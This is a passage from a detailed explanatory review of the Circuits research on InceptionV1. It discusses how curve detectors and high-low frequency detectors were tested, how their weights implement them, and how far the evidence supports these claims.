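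This is good evidence against the clock theory, since the drawings should have shown numerals or hands if the neuron relied on them. It is weaker evidence about faint curves, because many of the earlier neurons that feed 3b:379 are curve or line detectors. A drawing made from their contributions will tend to contain curved strokes, even where the photograph has only the slightest hint of a curve.

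### One labeller and more than 800 images

A more independent test was to have a person judge the pictures without knowing how the neuron had responded. Nick Cammarata, a leading member of the group, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He drew the same number at random from each band of activation, with bands 100 units wide, and used four labels:

- A curve had an orientation similar to the one in the feature visualization and crossed most of the image.
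- An imperfect curve was similar but had at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in the arc.
- An opposing curve was more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.
- An unrelated image had no curve.

Cammarata's labels separated cleanly by activation, and strong activations went with curves. But at weak activations, the neuron fired for many images he had labelled unrelated. The group replied that many of these did contain subtle curves, which the attribution drawings revealed. Cammarata had found them hard to judge because, after hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could not tell whether a faint curve was really in the picture. The group concluded that the neuron detected curves better than a person in these cases.

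The labeller may have been wrong where he disagreed with the neuron, but the experiment cannot establish this. If every disagreement counts as the labeller's mistake, no label can count against the neuron, and the evidence that he was wrong comes from drawings that tend to contain curves. A second person sorting the same images would have shown how much two people disagree over faint curves, but the group relied on Cammarata alone. He also knew what the neuron was supposed to detect, although he could not see its output. Labels for the other nine neurons would also have been useful, since the purity claim covers them too.

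### Why rare activations can matter

Strong activations are so rare that they can't be seen on a chart of how often each activation occurs. On the same chart, most of the images labelled as curves seemed to make the neuron fire weakly or not at all. The group attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. So many images don't make the neuron fire that, even with a small error rate, the mislabelled ones can outnumber all the strong activations. The group therefore did not report recall, the share of all curves that make the neuron fire.

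"Curve Detectors" weighted each activation by its size. Each activation contributes its value times its probability to the neuron's expected value, or average output. A hypothetical neuron with only four possible outputs shows how much difference this weighting makes.

| Output | Share of patches | Share of those patches with a curve | Contribution to average output | Part that comes from curves |
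|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 9% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 250 | 0.8% | 80% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If every patch counts equally, this neuron looks like a poor curve detector. Of the patches that make it fire, 26 per cent contain a curve, and it does not fire for 63 per cent of all curves. But curves account for 3.5 of the 7.5 units of its average output, or 47 per cent. The two strongest output values occur at 1 per cent of patches and supply 40 per cent of the total.

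For the real neuron, 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. The group called this measure conservative because operations such as max-pooling give strong activations extra importance.

The other 45 per cent of the neuron's average output came from images in which Cammarata saw no curve of the right kind, which is a problem for the purity claim. The group attributed these cases to labelling error and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Neither explanation is implausible, and the weakly activating images did not seem to share another subject, as one would expect if the neuron also detected something else. But the sampling adds uncertainty, because the low activation bands, which contain most of the firing, had no more labelled images than the rare high ones. An estimate for the whole neuron therefore depends heavily on a small number of difficult judgements.

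Contribution to expected value also assumes that an activation affects the rest of the network in proportion to its size. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured the effect directly in ResNet-50, a later image classifier, by setting one neuron at a time to zero and recording how much the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of its error, changed on each ImageNet validation image. The 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent. In the first of the network's four main stages, the top 10 per cent accounted for only 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if every image had an equal effect.

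Weak activations could also mean something different from strong ones. In the last stage of the network, neuron 136 responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. A study of only strong activations would miss the response to dog-like animals.

Oikarinen and Weng's result does not apply directly to curve detectors. They ranked whole images by a neuron's average output over all positions, so an image with one perfect curve on a blank background would rank low. They also added up changes in either direction, so helpful and harmful effects both raised the total. Still, their measurements make it hard to dismiss weak activations, and the Distill group's decision to sample the whole range of activations now looks like one of the better choices in its study. Six years after labelling the images, Cammarata acknowledged in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the share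 of neurons with a single job depends on how much one counts weak activations.

### Rotating photographs and drawing curves

In 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell pressed the group about its failure to use tuning curves and about the importance of families of neurons. Photographs that excite one curve detector should, when rotated by the right amount, excite the detector for a neighbouring orientation. To test this, the group took photographs that made the curve detectors fire, rotated them step by step and recorded every member of the family at each step. Each neuron's responses formed a smooth bump around its own orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing another began.

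Rotating a photograph gives better evidence for the family claim than ten separate feature visualizations, because only the picture's angle changes. If a neuron relied on a clock's numerals or a particular texture, its response would not normally fade as a neighbour's rose when the photograph turned. However, rotation does not change the curve's radius or remove the surrounding texture, so the group also drew curves from scratch.

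*Curve Detectors* tested the neurons on drawings of curves with different orientations and radii, and plotted the response to every combination as a heatmap. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings that produced the strongest responses had an orientation and curvature similar to those in the neuron's feature visualization. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. These results are the clearest evidence for generality, and they also support causality, since a plain drawing of a curve contains no wheel, cup or clock that could cause the response instead.

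The high responses formed a triangle on the heatmap because the neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. A tighter arc includes more directions, up to every direction in a full circle, so it is more likely to contain the piece that a given neuron responds to. A straight edge, in effect a curve of infinite radius, has only one direction and partly excites the neuron within a narrow band of orientations.

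Wisps ran through the triangle, where barely visible changes in the drawing moved the response by several standard deviations. The group described the neurons as fragile and reported the same weakness in other families, as early as the edge detectors of conv2d1. Because it had varied only two properties, it expected that altering every pixel freely could produce much worse cases. It proposed studying such attacks on single neurons in early vision, where the circuits are small enough to trace back to the input. The fragility limits what a researcher can infer from one response, because a low output for a particular image may reflect a tiny detail of how the curve fell on the pixels. It doesn't show that the neurons detect something other than curves.

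Angles were a harder test because the neurons tolerate many radii and respond partly to straight edges, so they might respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The group drew angles and varied them in a similar way. The responses fell along two lines on the heatmap, each marking the drawings in which one arm of the angle ran along the neuron's ideal curve. Responses were strongest where the lines met, in the drawings where the whole angle looked most like that curve. The group then rounded the angles in stages, and each rounder version produced a stronger maximum response than the one before, until the two lines had filled in to form the triangle.

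The more an angle resembles a curve, the more it excites a curve detector. This fits the claim that weak responses to angles follow from how the neuron works, though the researchers acknowledged that nobody can test every possible shape.

The group also tried using the neurons to trace curves. One prototype applied attribution to whole images, which separated lines and curves clearly but left comb-like artifacts along the edges. Another adjusted the control points of a spline, a type of smooth curve, to activate the curve neurons. After adding neurons that respond to butterflies, the group could fit splines to butterflies in photographs without writing any rules about wings. It did not compare these prototypes in detail with standard algorithms, which it expected to do better. The results suggest that the neurons respond to curves in fairly varied pictures, but they don't measure how reliably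 the neurons do so.

### Gaps, echoes and the rim of a cup

Heatmaps take up too much space for comparing whole families of neurons, so Cammarata devised the radial tuning curve, a circular plot in which the angle gives the curve's orientation and the distance from the centre gives the strength of the response. A neuron that responds to one range of orientations appears as a single petal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used the same plot for vision transformers, taking the highest response to any synthetic curve at each angle.

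For the ten neurons in mixed3b, the plot showed two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The ten neurons therefore do not cover every orientation equally well, contrary to a strict reading of the family claim. The group's partial explanation was that other neurons in the layer, which it called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two orientations and help fill the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the synthetic test on the same network and found the known neurons, the gaps, and further curve features that fill several of the gaps. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, ran a similar test and interpreted the neurons as slices of a single continuous representation of orientation.

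InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and their plots differ from layer to layer. In conv2d2, some neurons respond to several small curves nested inside one another, and others to a line with shorter lines branching off it. Many of the early curve neurons also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The group called these responses echoes. Echoes remain in mixed3a but are absent from mixed3b, so the ten neurons there are more selective than the neurons that feed into them.

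By mixed4a, it is less clear whether "curve detector" is the right name. The group thought it better to call neuron 4a:406 a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, because photographs that make it fire show the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle. Its plot alone suggests an untidy curve detector that responds to upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Detecting tilted circles would explain the extra responses, because a rim seen at an angle is a flattened circle with more than one curved part.

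The group presented 4a:406 as an example of how interpretation can be subjective. People usually treat abstract shapes and everyday objects as separate categories, but in mixed4a a researcher has to decide where the boundary is. The same difficulty affects the purity claim, because whether an extra response counts as a second function depends on how the first is described. Someone who had run only the synthetic tests on 4a:406 would have given it the wrong name, or at least a less useful one, which is a good reason to use several kinds of evidence.

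The group argued that it was unlikely to have missed something large about a neuron if several different methods all gave the same account of it. Olah and colleagues did not rule out a rare second cause of firing, but said that any other stimulus must be uncommon or have a weaker effect. The behavioural tests support that claim for 3b:379. They are also strong evidence that the other nine neurons respond to curves, but weaker evidence that those neurons respond to nothing else.

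The study took months, which raised another doubt, because a network with thousands of neurons cannot be studied this way one family at a time. The group replied that it had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and that people can usually see a neuron's main function within seconds from a visualization and some photographs. The longer study confirmed the first impression of the curve neurons. But the group had picked curves partly because they were easy to test, so this is limited evidence that first impressions hold for harder neurons. In his June 2020 slides, Olah asked, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?", and answered with experiments on the weights, not with more pictures. Few researchers took up the full checklist. Bocini (2025), in a thesis on evaluating neurons, observed that claims to understand a neuron were still commonly based mainly on how selectively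 it activates.

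## How the curve detectors are computed, December 2020 to February 2021

The tests of June 2020 showed what makes the curve neurons fire, but not how the network computes that response from pixels. Between December 2020 and February 2021 the group published three essays on this question, covering symmetry in the weights, the curve circuit and methods for examining weights. An explanation of the weights can be tested more strictly than a description of behaviour, because anyone who understands how the weights detect curves should be able to write new weights that do the same, and the group did so.

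### From edges to arcs

The network builds the ten curve neurons one layer at a time, starting from the Gabor filters of conv2d0. In conv2d1, perpendicular lines inhibit the edge detectors, which makes them more selective for angle. This layer can't join edges into longer shapes because its window covers a single position. With its 3×3 window, conv2d2 joins edges in a row into lines. It also joins edges whose angle changes slightly from one position to the next into tiny curves. The network builds larger curves from these in mixed3a, then combines curves and lines into the detectors in mixed3b.

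At every step from conv2d2 onward, a shape detector has positive weights from detectors of simpler shapes along the shape's outline, each aligned with the outline at that point.

*Curve Detectors* describes two specialised kinds of neuron in conv2d2 that contribute to this process. The group believed that the neurons for nested curves help later neurons accept a wide range of radii. This is plausible because a neuron that prefers several radii at once does not limit later layers to one radius. Later curve detectors also take input from the neurons for branched lines, which the group named combed edges, and this partly explains why those detectors respond to comb-like teeth.

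In the last step, a curve neuron in mixed3b is connected to each neuron in mixed3a by a 5×5 grid of weights. When the mixed3a neuron detects curves of the same orientation, the strong positive weights form an arc across the grid, with small negative or zero weights around it. *Zoom In* describes this as a search for "tangent curves", small curves that line up with the large one at every point. When the mixed3a neuron detects curves of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. When its orientation differs only slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that it matches better.

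An invented example shows what the negative weights contribute. Suppose a neuron detects arches (curves that bulge upward) and takes input from two earlier neurons at the left, top and right of the arc. At each position, its weight is +2 from a detector of small arches and −3 from a detector of small sagging curves. Its bias is −10.

| Stimulus | Small-arch detector at the three positions | Small-sag detector at the three positions | Weighted sum | After the bias | After the ReLU |
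|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete arch | 8, 10, 8 | 1, 1, 1 | 52 − 9 = 43 | 33 | 33 |
| Arch without its right end | 8, 10, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 36 − 6 = 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Straight line | 3, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 3 | 20 − 30 = −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Shallow sagging curve | 3, 3, 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 18 − 72 = −54 | −64 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the line would give 20 − 10 = 10 and the sagging curve 18 − 10 = 8, so the neuron would fire for both. The problem comes from the small-arch detector, which responds a little to curves that bulge the wrong way. The real curve neurons in mixed3a have the same flaw, seen in their echoes at 180 degrees, but those in mixed3b do not. Inhibition from opposed detectors probably removes the echoes. It also explains why the photographs that gave 3b:379 its most negative values showed curves turned well away from its own orientation.

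Colour enters the circuit by a similar route. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, traced how the network connects colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, to line detectors. Colour contrast across the line excites the line detector, whatever the hues, and contrast along the line inhibits it. Line detectors feed the curve neurons, so this probably explains part of the curve neurons' preference for different colours on their two sides.

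### The same weights, rotated

Each of the ten neurons takes input from 256 neurons in mixed3a. One neuron's weights are roughly a rotated copy of another's, a relationship the group called equivariance, a term from mathematics. This makes the ten sets of weights much faster to explain than if they were unrelated.

A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set. This means that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. For the curve neurons, x is an image patch and f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' outputs. On the left of the equation, g rotates the patch. On the right, it moves each output along the list to the neuron for the new orientation. If the ten preferred orientations were exactly 36 degrees apart and a curve produced the outputs (9, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4), rotating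 the curve by 36 degrees would produce (4, 9, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The real neurons satisfy the equation only approximately because their orientations are unevenly spaced and leave gaps.

The weights have a matching symmetry, which Olah and colleagues wrote as W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), where a is an earlier neuron, b is a later one, and T replaces each with its rotated counterpart. The connection therefore depends only on the angle between the two detectors. Their example uses four earlier and four later curve detectors at 90-degree intervals. These form 16 pairs, each connected by a grid of 25 weights, for a total of 400 weights. If the symmetry were perfect, a reader would have to understand only four grids, or 100 weights, for detectors that differ by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The other 12 would be rotated copies. Over the whole curve circuit, the symmetry reduces the amount to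 explain by a factor of about 50.

The group chose those four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so they show the pattern most clearly. Geometry is another reason to expect less tidy results elsewhere. A 5×5 grid lands exactly on itself only when turned by a multiple of 90 degrees, so a rotation of 36 degrees spreads the weights over neighbouring squares.

The symmetry can also disappear from one layer to the next. A circle looks the same at every rotation, and the network builds a circle detector by giving it positive weights from curve detectors of all orientations, each at its own place around the ring. It builds small circle detectors in mixed3a this way from the small curve detectors of conv2d2, and large ones in mixed4a from the curve detectors of mixed3b. The circle detectors use the curve neurons as expected if those neurons detect curves, which was one of the group's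 seven arguments that they do.

Rotation is only one of the symmetries. Some neurons come in several hues and others in several sizes, though the sizes usually appear in different layers. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs, such as the left-facing and right-facing dog heads, become frequent. Olah and colleagues also included cases that don't strictly fit the mathematical definition, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head.

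Engineers can build equivariance into a network by forcing some neurons to be rotated copies of one another, just as a convolutional layer forces a detector to be the same at every position. The group predicted that if the families of rotated neurons in InceptionV1 are real, a network built this way would learn similar ones. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons came in 16 rotated copies and the other half were forced to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was, in the group's word, "abysmal", because nobody had tuned it. But its mixed3b layer had counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary, and fur-parting detectors, and of its "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out.

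Olah and colleagues counted this as a successful and far from trivial prediction. It is decent evidence that curves and fur partings are useful for an image classifier to detect at any angle, but not that families form, because the design forced features into families. The group also matched the two sets of features by eye, and a large set of unfamiliar features gives a person many chances to find a resemblance.

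Later research measured equivariance without relying on visual inspection. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) credits the thread's careful manual work as an inspiration and introduces a measure that can be compared across layers at different depths. It reports that networks whose intermediate features follow shifts of the image more closely tend to be more accurate on ImageNet. Altering the training images, using a smaller network and using convolutions all increased learned equivariance. The accuracy result concerns shifts rather than rotations, so it supports the general idea that networks benefit from learning symmetries but does not test the curve family.

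Equivariance saves effort only after someone has found an equivariant family, which can require looking through many neurons. The group also warned that one member of a family may have slightly different connections from the rest, and anyone who studies one neuron and assumes the others match will miss the difference.

### Making weights readable

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared a trained network to a compiled computer program, which contains all the instructions but none of the variable names that help a reader understand them. As far as they knew, nobody before the Circuits project had explained the weights between hidden layers as meaningful algorithms. To give neurons the equivalent of variable names, they drew each one as its feature visualization and placed the grid of weights connecting two neurons between their pictures.

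A neuron's label can be wrong. Olah later addressed this worry in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, saying that the pictures are only labels and that the weights define each neuron in terms of earlier ones. Anyone who doubts a label can check the weights one layer further back, and continue to the pixels if necessary. For curve neurons, that means going back through only four layers.

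The bottleneck makes this harder, because its 32 intermediate channels often respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The group therefore skipped them and used the product of the two tables of weights, which it called the expanded weights. If B(j, i) is the weight from earlier neuron i to intermediate channel j, and K(p, j) is the weight from that channel at position p to the curve neuron, the expanded weight is

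W(p, i) = Σⱼ K(p, j) · B(j, i), summed over the 32 channels.

Expanded weights can mislead because they ignore the ReLU. Suppose a channel has no bias, a weight of +1 from neuron A, a weight of −1 from neuron B, and a weight of +2 to the curve neuron. The expanded weights are then +2 for A and −2 for B. If A outputs 5 and B outputs 3, the channel's value is 2 and it adds 4 to the curve neuron's total, which matches the expanded weights (10 − 6 = 4). If A outputs 3 and B outputs 5, the channel's value is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the channel adds nothing, but the expanded weights give 6 − 10 = −4. In this example, B can cancel A's contribution but can't push the total any lower, although its expanded weight looks like ordinary inhibition.

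The group generally calculated expanded weights from gradients, after replacing each non-linear operation with the closest linear one. This also works across several layers. For instance, 3b:208 detects a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs in mixed3a are detectors that compare black and white with colour. Its expanded weights to conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a, make it easier to see that these inputs together check for an absence of colour in the middle.

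Over several layers, the missing ReLUs can also hide a connection completely. Neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. It uses high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Suppose a fine-texture detector in conv2d2 connects to one of these with a weight of +2 and to its mirror image with a weight of −2, and both connect to 3b:345 with a weight of +1. The expanded weight is 2 − 2 = 0, as if fine texture had no effect. But when the fine-texture detector outputs 10, the first frequency detector outputs 20, the ReLU sets the second to 0, and 3b:345 receives 20. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation between neuron 89 of conv2d2 and 3b:345.

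Even with good labels, there are too many weights to read. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 25 × 256 = 6,400 expanded weights. To summarise them, the group used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table by the product of two smaller ones:

W(p, i) ≈ Σₖ S(p, k) · C(k, i)

Each value of k is a factor. C(k, i) is the share of earlier neuron i in factor k, and S(p, k) is the strength of factor k at position p. The algorithm chooses S and C to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. Ordinary NMF requires every entry to be zero or more, so parts can add up but never cancel. Since weights can be negative, the group used a one-sided version that allows negative strengths in S but not negative shares in C. With three factors, S has 75 entries and C has 768, so 843 numbers approximate 6,400 weights. The three factors can be shown in red, green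 and blue, so that one small coloured picture represents a neuron's weights.

The invented arch detector would need only two factors. One would contain the small-arch detector, with a strength of +2 at each position, and the other the small-sag detector, with a strength of −3. Real neurons are rarely this simple. Voss and colleagues noted that a single factor may mix unrelated neurons, and that the ReLU acts on neurons, not factors, which complicates the analysis. Giving each later neuron its own factors also makes it hard to combine the results into a picture of the whole layer.

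### Curve detectors written by hand

One member of the group rebuilt the curve detectors from a description of what they do, using a short Python program to set the weights of a new network without consulting those of InceptionV1. Olah had already shown the result in his slides of June 2020, which describe hundreds of neurons over five layers that end in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (January 2021) credits Olah with the original hand-made network and Cammarata with expanding it for publication, and jokingly calls it an "artificial artificial neural network".

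The circuit has around 50,000 weights, too many to sensibly type in one by one, but equivariance makes a short program sufficient. In outline, the program needs a template for each kind of connection, such as positive weights along an arc from similarly oriented curves, and a rule for rotating that template to each orientation. The finished network therefore also tests the claim that a few rotated patterns explain most of what the curve neurons do.

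To compare the hand-made neurons with the trained ones, the group drew synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations and recorded how strongly both sets responded. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-made neurons "approximate" the trained ones across that range. Olah and colleagues had written in *Zoom In* that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Both descriptions could apply to anything from a near-perfect copy to one with the right general shape. The hand-made neurons did not handle varied colours and textures as well as the originals do, and drawings of plain curves barely test that ability, so the comparison favours the hand-made neurons.

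The gap in colour and texture is not surprising, because Cammarata found that, in the early layers, shape neurons take in more sophisticated texture and colour information from one layer to the next. The hand-made version keeps the geometry but leaves out most of this information. It shows that the arrangement of edges, lines and arcs is enough to produce neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, although responding to curves in photographs requires more.

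In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called the ability to write weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". The standard is higher than most interpretability research has to meet, because a wrong or vague explanation would be unlikely to produce a working detector. However, a working copy shows only that the explanation describes one way to detect curves, and InceptionV1 might use another that gives similar responses. The evidence against this possibility comes from the trained weights, where the arcs of positive and negative weights are visible. Reading the weights is not enough on its own either, because a reader may notice only the tidy ones.

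The clean-room rule kept the trained weights out of the copy, but it did not prevent other kinds of bias. The people who made the copy had spent months studying how the originals respond and knew what result they wanted.

The largest gap in the explanation is the many small weights that the group could not account for. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing. But Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much of the explanation lies in the small weights, and thought it could be an important part, because some neurons do respond to unrelated things.

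Small weights are hard to dismiss because their contributions can add up. Suppose that 100 of a neuron's 6,400 weights are 2 and the other 6,300 are 0.05 in size, half of them negative, and that the earlier neurons have outputs of around 1. On a typical image, the small contributions mostly cancel. If they vary independently, their sum is usually around 0.05 × √6,300, or 4, compared with as much as 200 from the large weights. But an image that excited only the earlier neurons connected by positive small weights would add 0.05 × 3,150, or about 158. Ignoring the small weights would therefore cause little error on most images but a large error on a few. A similar effect might contribute to the fragility that the group found when it tested the neurons on drawings.

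One way to find out which weights matter is to remove some and see whether the neuron still responds as before. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses this approach to reduce a network to the parts that preserve a chosen feature. It calls the thread's method "a promising template" and praises the visual intuition gained by placing feature visualizations next to the weights that connect them.

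Olah later saw superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, as the main obstacle to this kind of work. In the talk, he said that until researchers understand it, they can't fully understand a network's weights or rule out unexpected behaviour. The problem affects the curve circuit because the hand-made network copies a family of neurons, so even a perfect copy would omit the extra curve features that Gorton found outside that family.

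The account also stops at the curve neurons, so it does not cover how much these ten neurons help InceptionV1 recognise a clock. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, distinguishes circuits that run from a network's input to its output from circuits that end partway through. He puts the curve circuit in the second group because its output is a neuron that represents a curve's orientation.

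## High-low frequency detectors, January 2021

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) studies a family of neurons that nobody in the group had expected. It addresses a possible objection to the group's work on curves, that the researchers found them because they knew to look for them and that their methods would fail on features nobody would think of. Curves were easy to anticipate because neuroscientists had already found cells that respond to them in the visual cortex of animals, and it is easy to guess how a network could build a curve detector from edges.

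High-low frequency detectors are a family of fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a. Each responds to fine texture on one side of its window and smooth texture on the other. Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image, so gravel or print has a high frequency and a clear sky has a low one. Olah first noted the neurons, and he and his colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that the family had confused them at first but seemed simple and elegant in retrospect.

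"High-Low Frequency Detectors" is a real but limited test of whether the method finds only what people expect. It shows that researchers can start from a puzzling neuron and arrive at a clear description. It can't show how many neurons have no description a person would recognise, and the group could not categorise many of the neurons in mixed3b, the next layer.

### What makes the neurons fire

The optimized images all had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, at a different angle for each neuron. When the group added the diversity term for neuron 3a:136, the difference in frequency remained in every image. Other patterns appeared along the boundary, but Schubert and colleagues thought these probably lay outside the part of the image that affects the neuron.

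The photographs that excited 3a:136 most strongly had little else in common. They included a microphone's lattice, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Many showed a sharp, textured object against a background that was blurred because the camera had focused on something close. Others, such as the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen or the text of a watermark, had no such blur. The group concluded that the neurons are not boundary detectors, because they also fire where the texture changes within a single object.

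The group tested how the neurons responded to orientation using artificial images in which a fine pattern met a coarse one. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the result did not depend on one choice of pattern. Each neuron responded only within a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees. The images contained no feathers or microphones, so the change of frequency must be enough to activate the neurons.

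The evidence for high-low frequency detectors is thinner than for 3b:379, the curve neuron the group studied most closely. Schubert and colleagues looked at the photographs that excited a neuron most, not at the whole range of activation. The claim that the fifteen neurons respond to nothing else therefore rests mainly on the optimized images, which are a poor guide to weak responses. The group's best argument was the circuit, but the group did not write these detectors by hand, as it had done for curves.

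### Where the orientation comes from

Schubert and colleagues saw at least two ways a neuron could come to respond to a change of texture in one particular direction. In one, which they called the equivariant→equivariant hypothesis, the previous layer, conv2d2, already contains neurons for such changes, and mixed3a only copies or refines them. The network makes its larger curve detectors this way.

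The alternative was that conv2d2 detects fine and smooth texture without regard to direction. The orientation would then come entirely from the layout of the weights, meaning where in the window each kind of texture excites or inhibits the neuron. The group called this the invariant→equivariant hypothesis. If it is right, detectors for different angles should all take their input from the same conv2d2 neurons, with the weights arranged differently. If the orientation already exists in conv2d2, they should take their input from different neurons there.

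The group began with 3a:110. Most of the conv2d2 neurons strongly connected to it either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors have the same two clusters of inputs, with the weights rotated to match each detector's orientation. One cluster responds to fine textures in general and the other to smooth ones. The invariant→equivariant hypothesis predicts this pattern.

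Within each column of the grid, the weights roughly follow the ratio 1, 2, 1. Schubert and colleagues noticed that this resembles the Sobel filter, a standard formula that finds edges in images by subtracting the brightness on one side from that on the other. A high-low frequency detector does something similar with texture.

Suppose an invented detector has a 3×3 window. Its weights from a fine-texture signal are +1, +2 and +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle, and −1, −2 and −1 down the right. Its weights from a smooth-texture signal are the same with the signs reversed. Each signal is 5 where its texture is present and 0 elsewhere, and the detector's bias is −25.

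| Image | From the fine-texture signal | From the smooth-texture signal | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Smooth left, fine right | −20 | −20 | −65 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 20 − 20 = 0 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Fine left, neither texture on the right | 20 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Fine top, smooth bottom | 0 | 0 | −25 | 0 |

The detector fires only when both textures are on the correct sides. Turning the whole grid of weights by 90 degrees would make a detector for the image in the last row, without changing the two signals.

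To check that the clusters were real, the group applied non-negative matrix factorization, the method it used to summarise large tables of weights, with two factors. Each factor is a weighted mixture of conv2d2 neurons. The five largest coefficients ranged from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency factor, so each signal is spread across several neurons. This fits the claim in *Zoom In* that a feature can be a direction in a layer. The individual neurons also make sense here, but the mixture is simpler to describe.

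A factorization set to two factors always produces two, so the group also tested whether these were meaningful. It drew images with a single texture, varied the wavelength from the full width of the image to a tenth of it, and rotated the pattern. The high-frequency factor responded to short wavelengths and the low-frequency factor to long ones, and rotation had little effect on either. The high-frequency factor also responded slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why the optimized images had those colours on their fine-textured side.

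The bottleneck between conv2d2 and these neurons already does something similar to the factorization. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged that this might partly explain why the factors came out so cleanly. They found similar factors in networks without the bottleneck, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Neuron 181 of conv2d2 looked like an exception because it seems to detect a contrast between textures and so already has a spatial structure. If 3a:70 used that structure, its weights from neuron 181 should form a positive stripe down the middle of the window, where the two textures meet. Instead, the weights followed the layout of the high-frequency factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall, so the network apparently uses neuron 181 as another detector of fine texture.

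The group therefore had good reason to prefer the invariant→equivariant hypothesis, at least for the strongest connections. It did not report how much of the total weight the two factors account for, so weaker connections might still depend somewhat on orientation.

In their December 2020 essay on equivariance, Olah and colleagues had presented this circuit as an example of the simplest kind, because only the later neurons have an orientation. Understanding a connection between two curve detectors requires knowing the angle between them, but here only the later neuron's angle matters. The network also uses the reverse layout, in which neurons with an orientation feed into one without. Colour-contrast detectors of every orientation, each with green on one side and purple on the other, combine into a neuron that detects a green centre surrounded by purple, or a purple centre surrounded by green.

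### What the next layer does with them

Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by how strongly the high-low frequency detectors connect to them. They measured strength with the L2 norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, which counts excitation and inhibition alike. Eight of the top twenty neurons help detect boundaries. The others include detectors for bumps, for line-like and curve-like shapes, and for a texture surrounded by a different one.

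Boundary detection is the largest single use of the high-low frequency detectors, and the group called it by far the most important. But it accounts for only eight of the twenty neurons ranked by connection weight, and that ranking does not measure how much each neuron's behaviour depends on the connection. Nobody on the project removed the fifteen detectors to see how well the boundary detectors worked without them.

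Neuron 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries, takes strong positive input along a vertical line from high-low frequency detectors facing either way. This makes sense because an object may be more or less textured than its background. The other boundary neurons that the group showed also had very similar weights from detectors facing opposite ways. Neuron 3b:345 also takes input from edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

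Inhibition can be as informative as excitation. High-low frequency detectors at some angles excite neuron 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, and those at other angles inhibit it. They inhibit it where the surface should be continuous, so a change of texture there counts as evidence against a double boundary.

### Counterparts in other networks

The group looked for high-low frequency detectors in three other networks and found single neurons that seemed to match, without having to construct mixtures of neurons. They also compared the circuits, but in a slightly different set of networks.

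| Network | Layer with the detectors | Depth in the network | Weights compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | Yes |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | No, InceptionV3 instead |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% | Yes |

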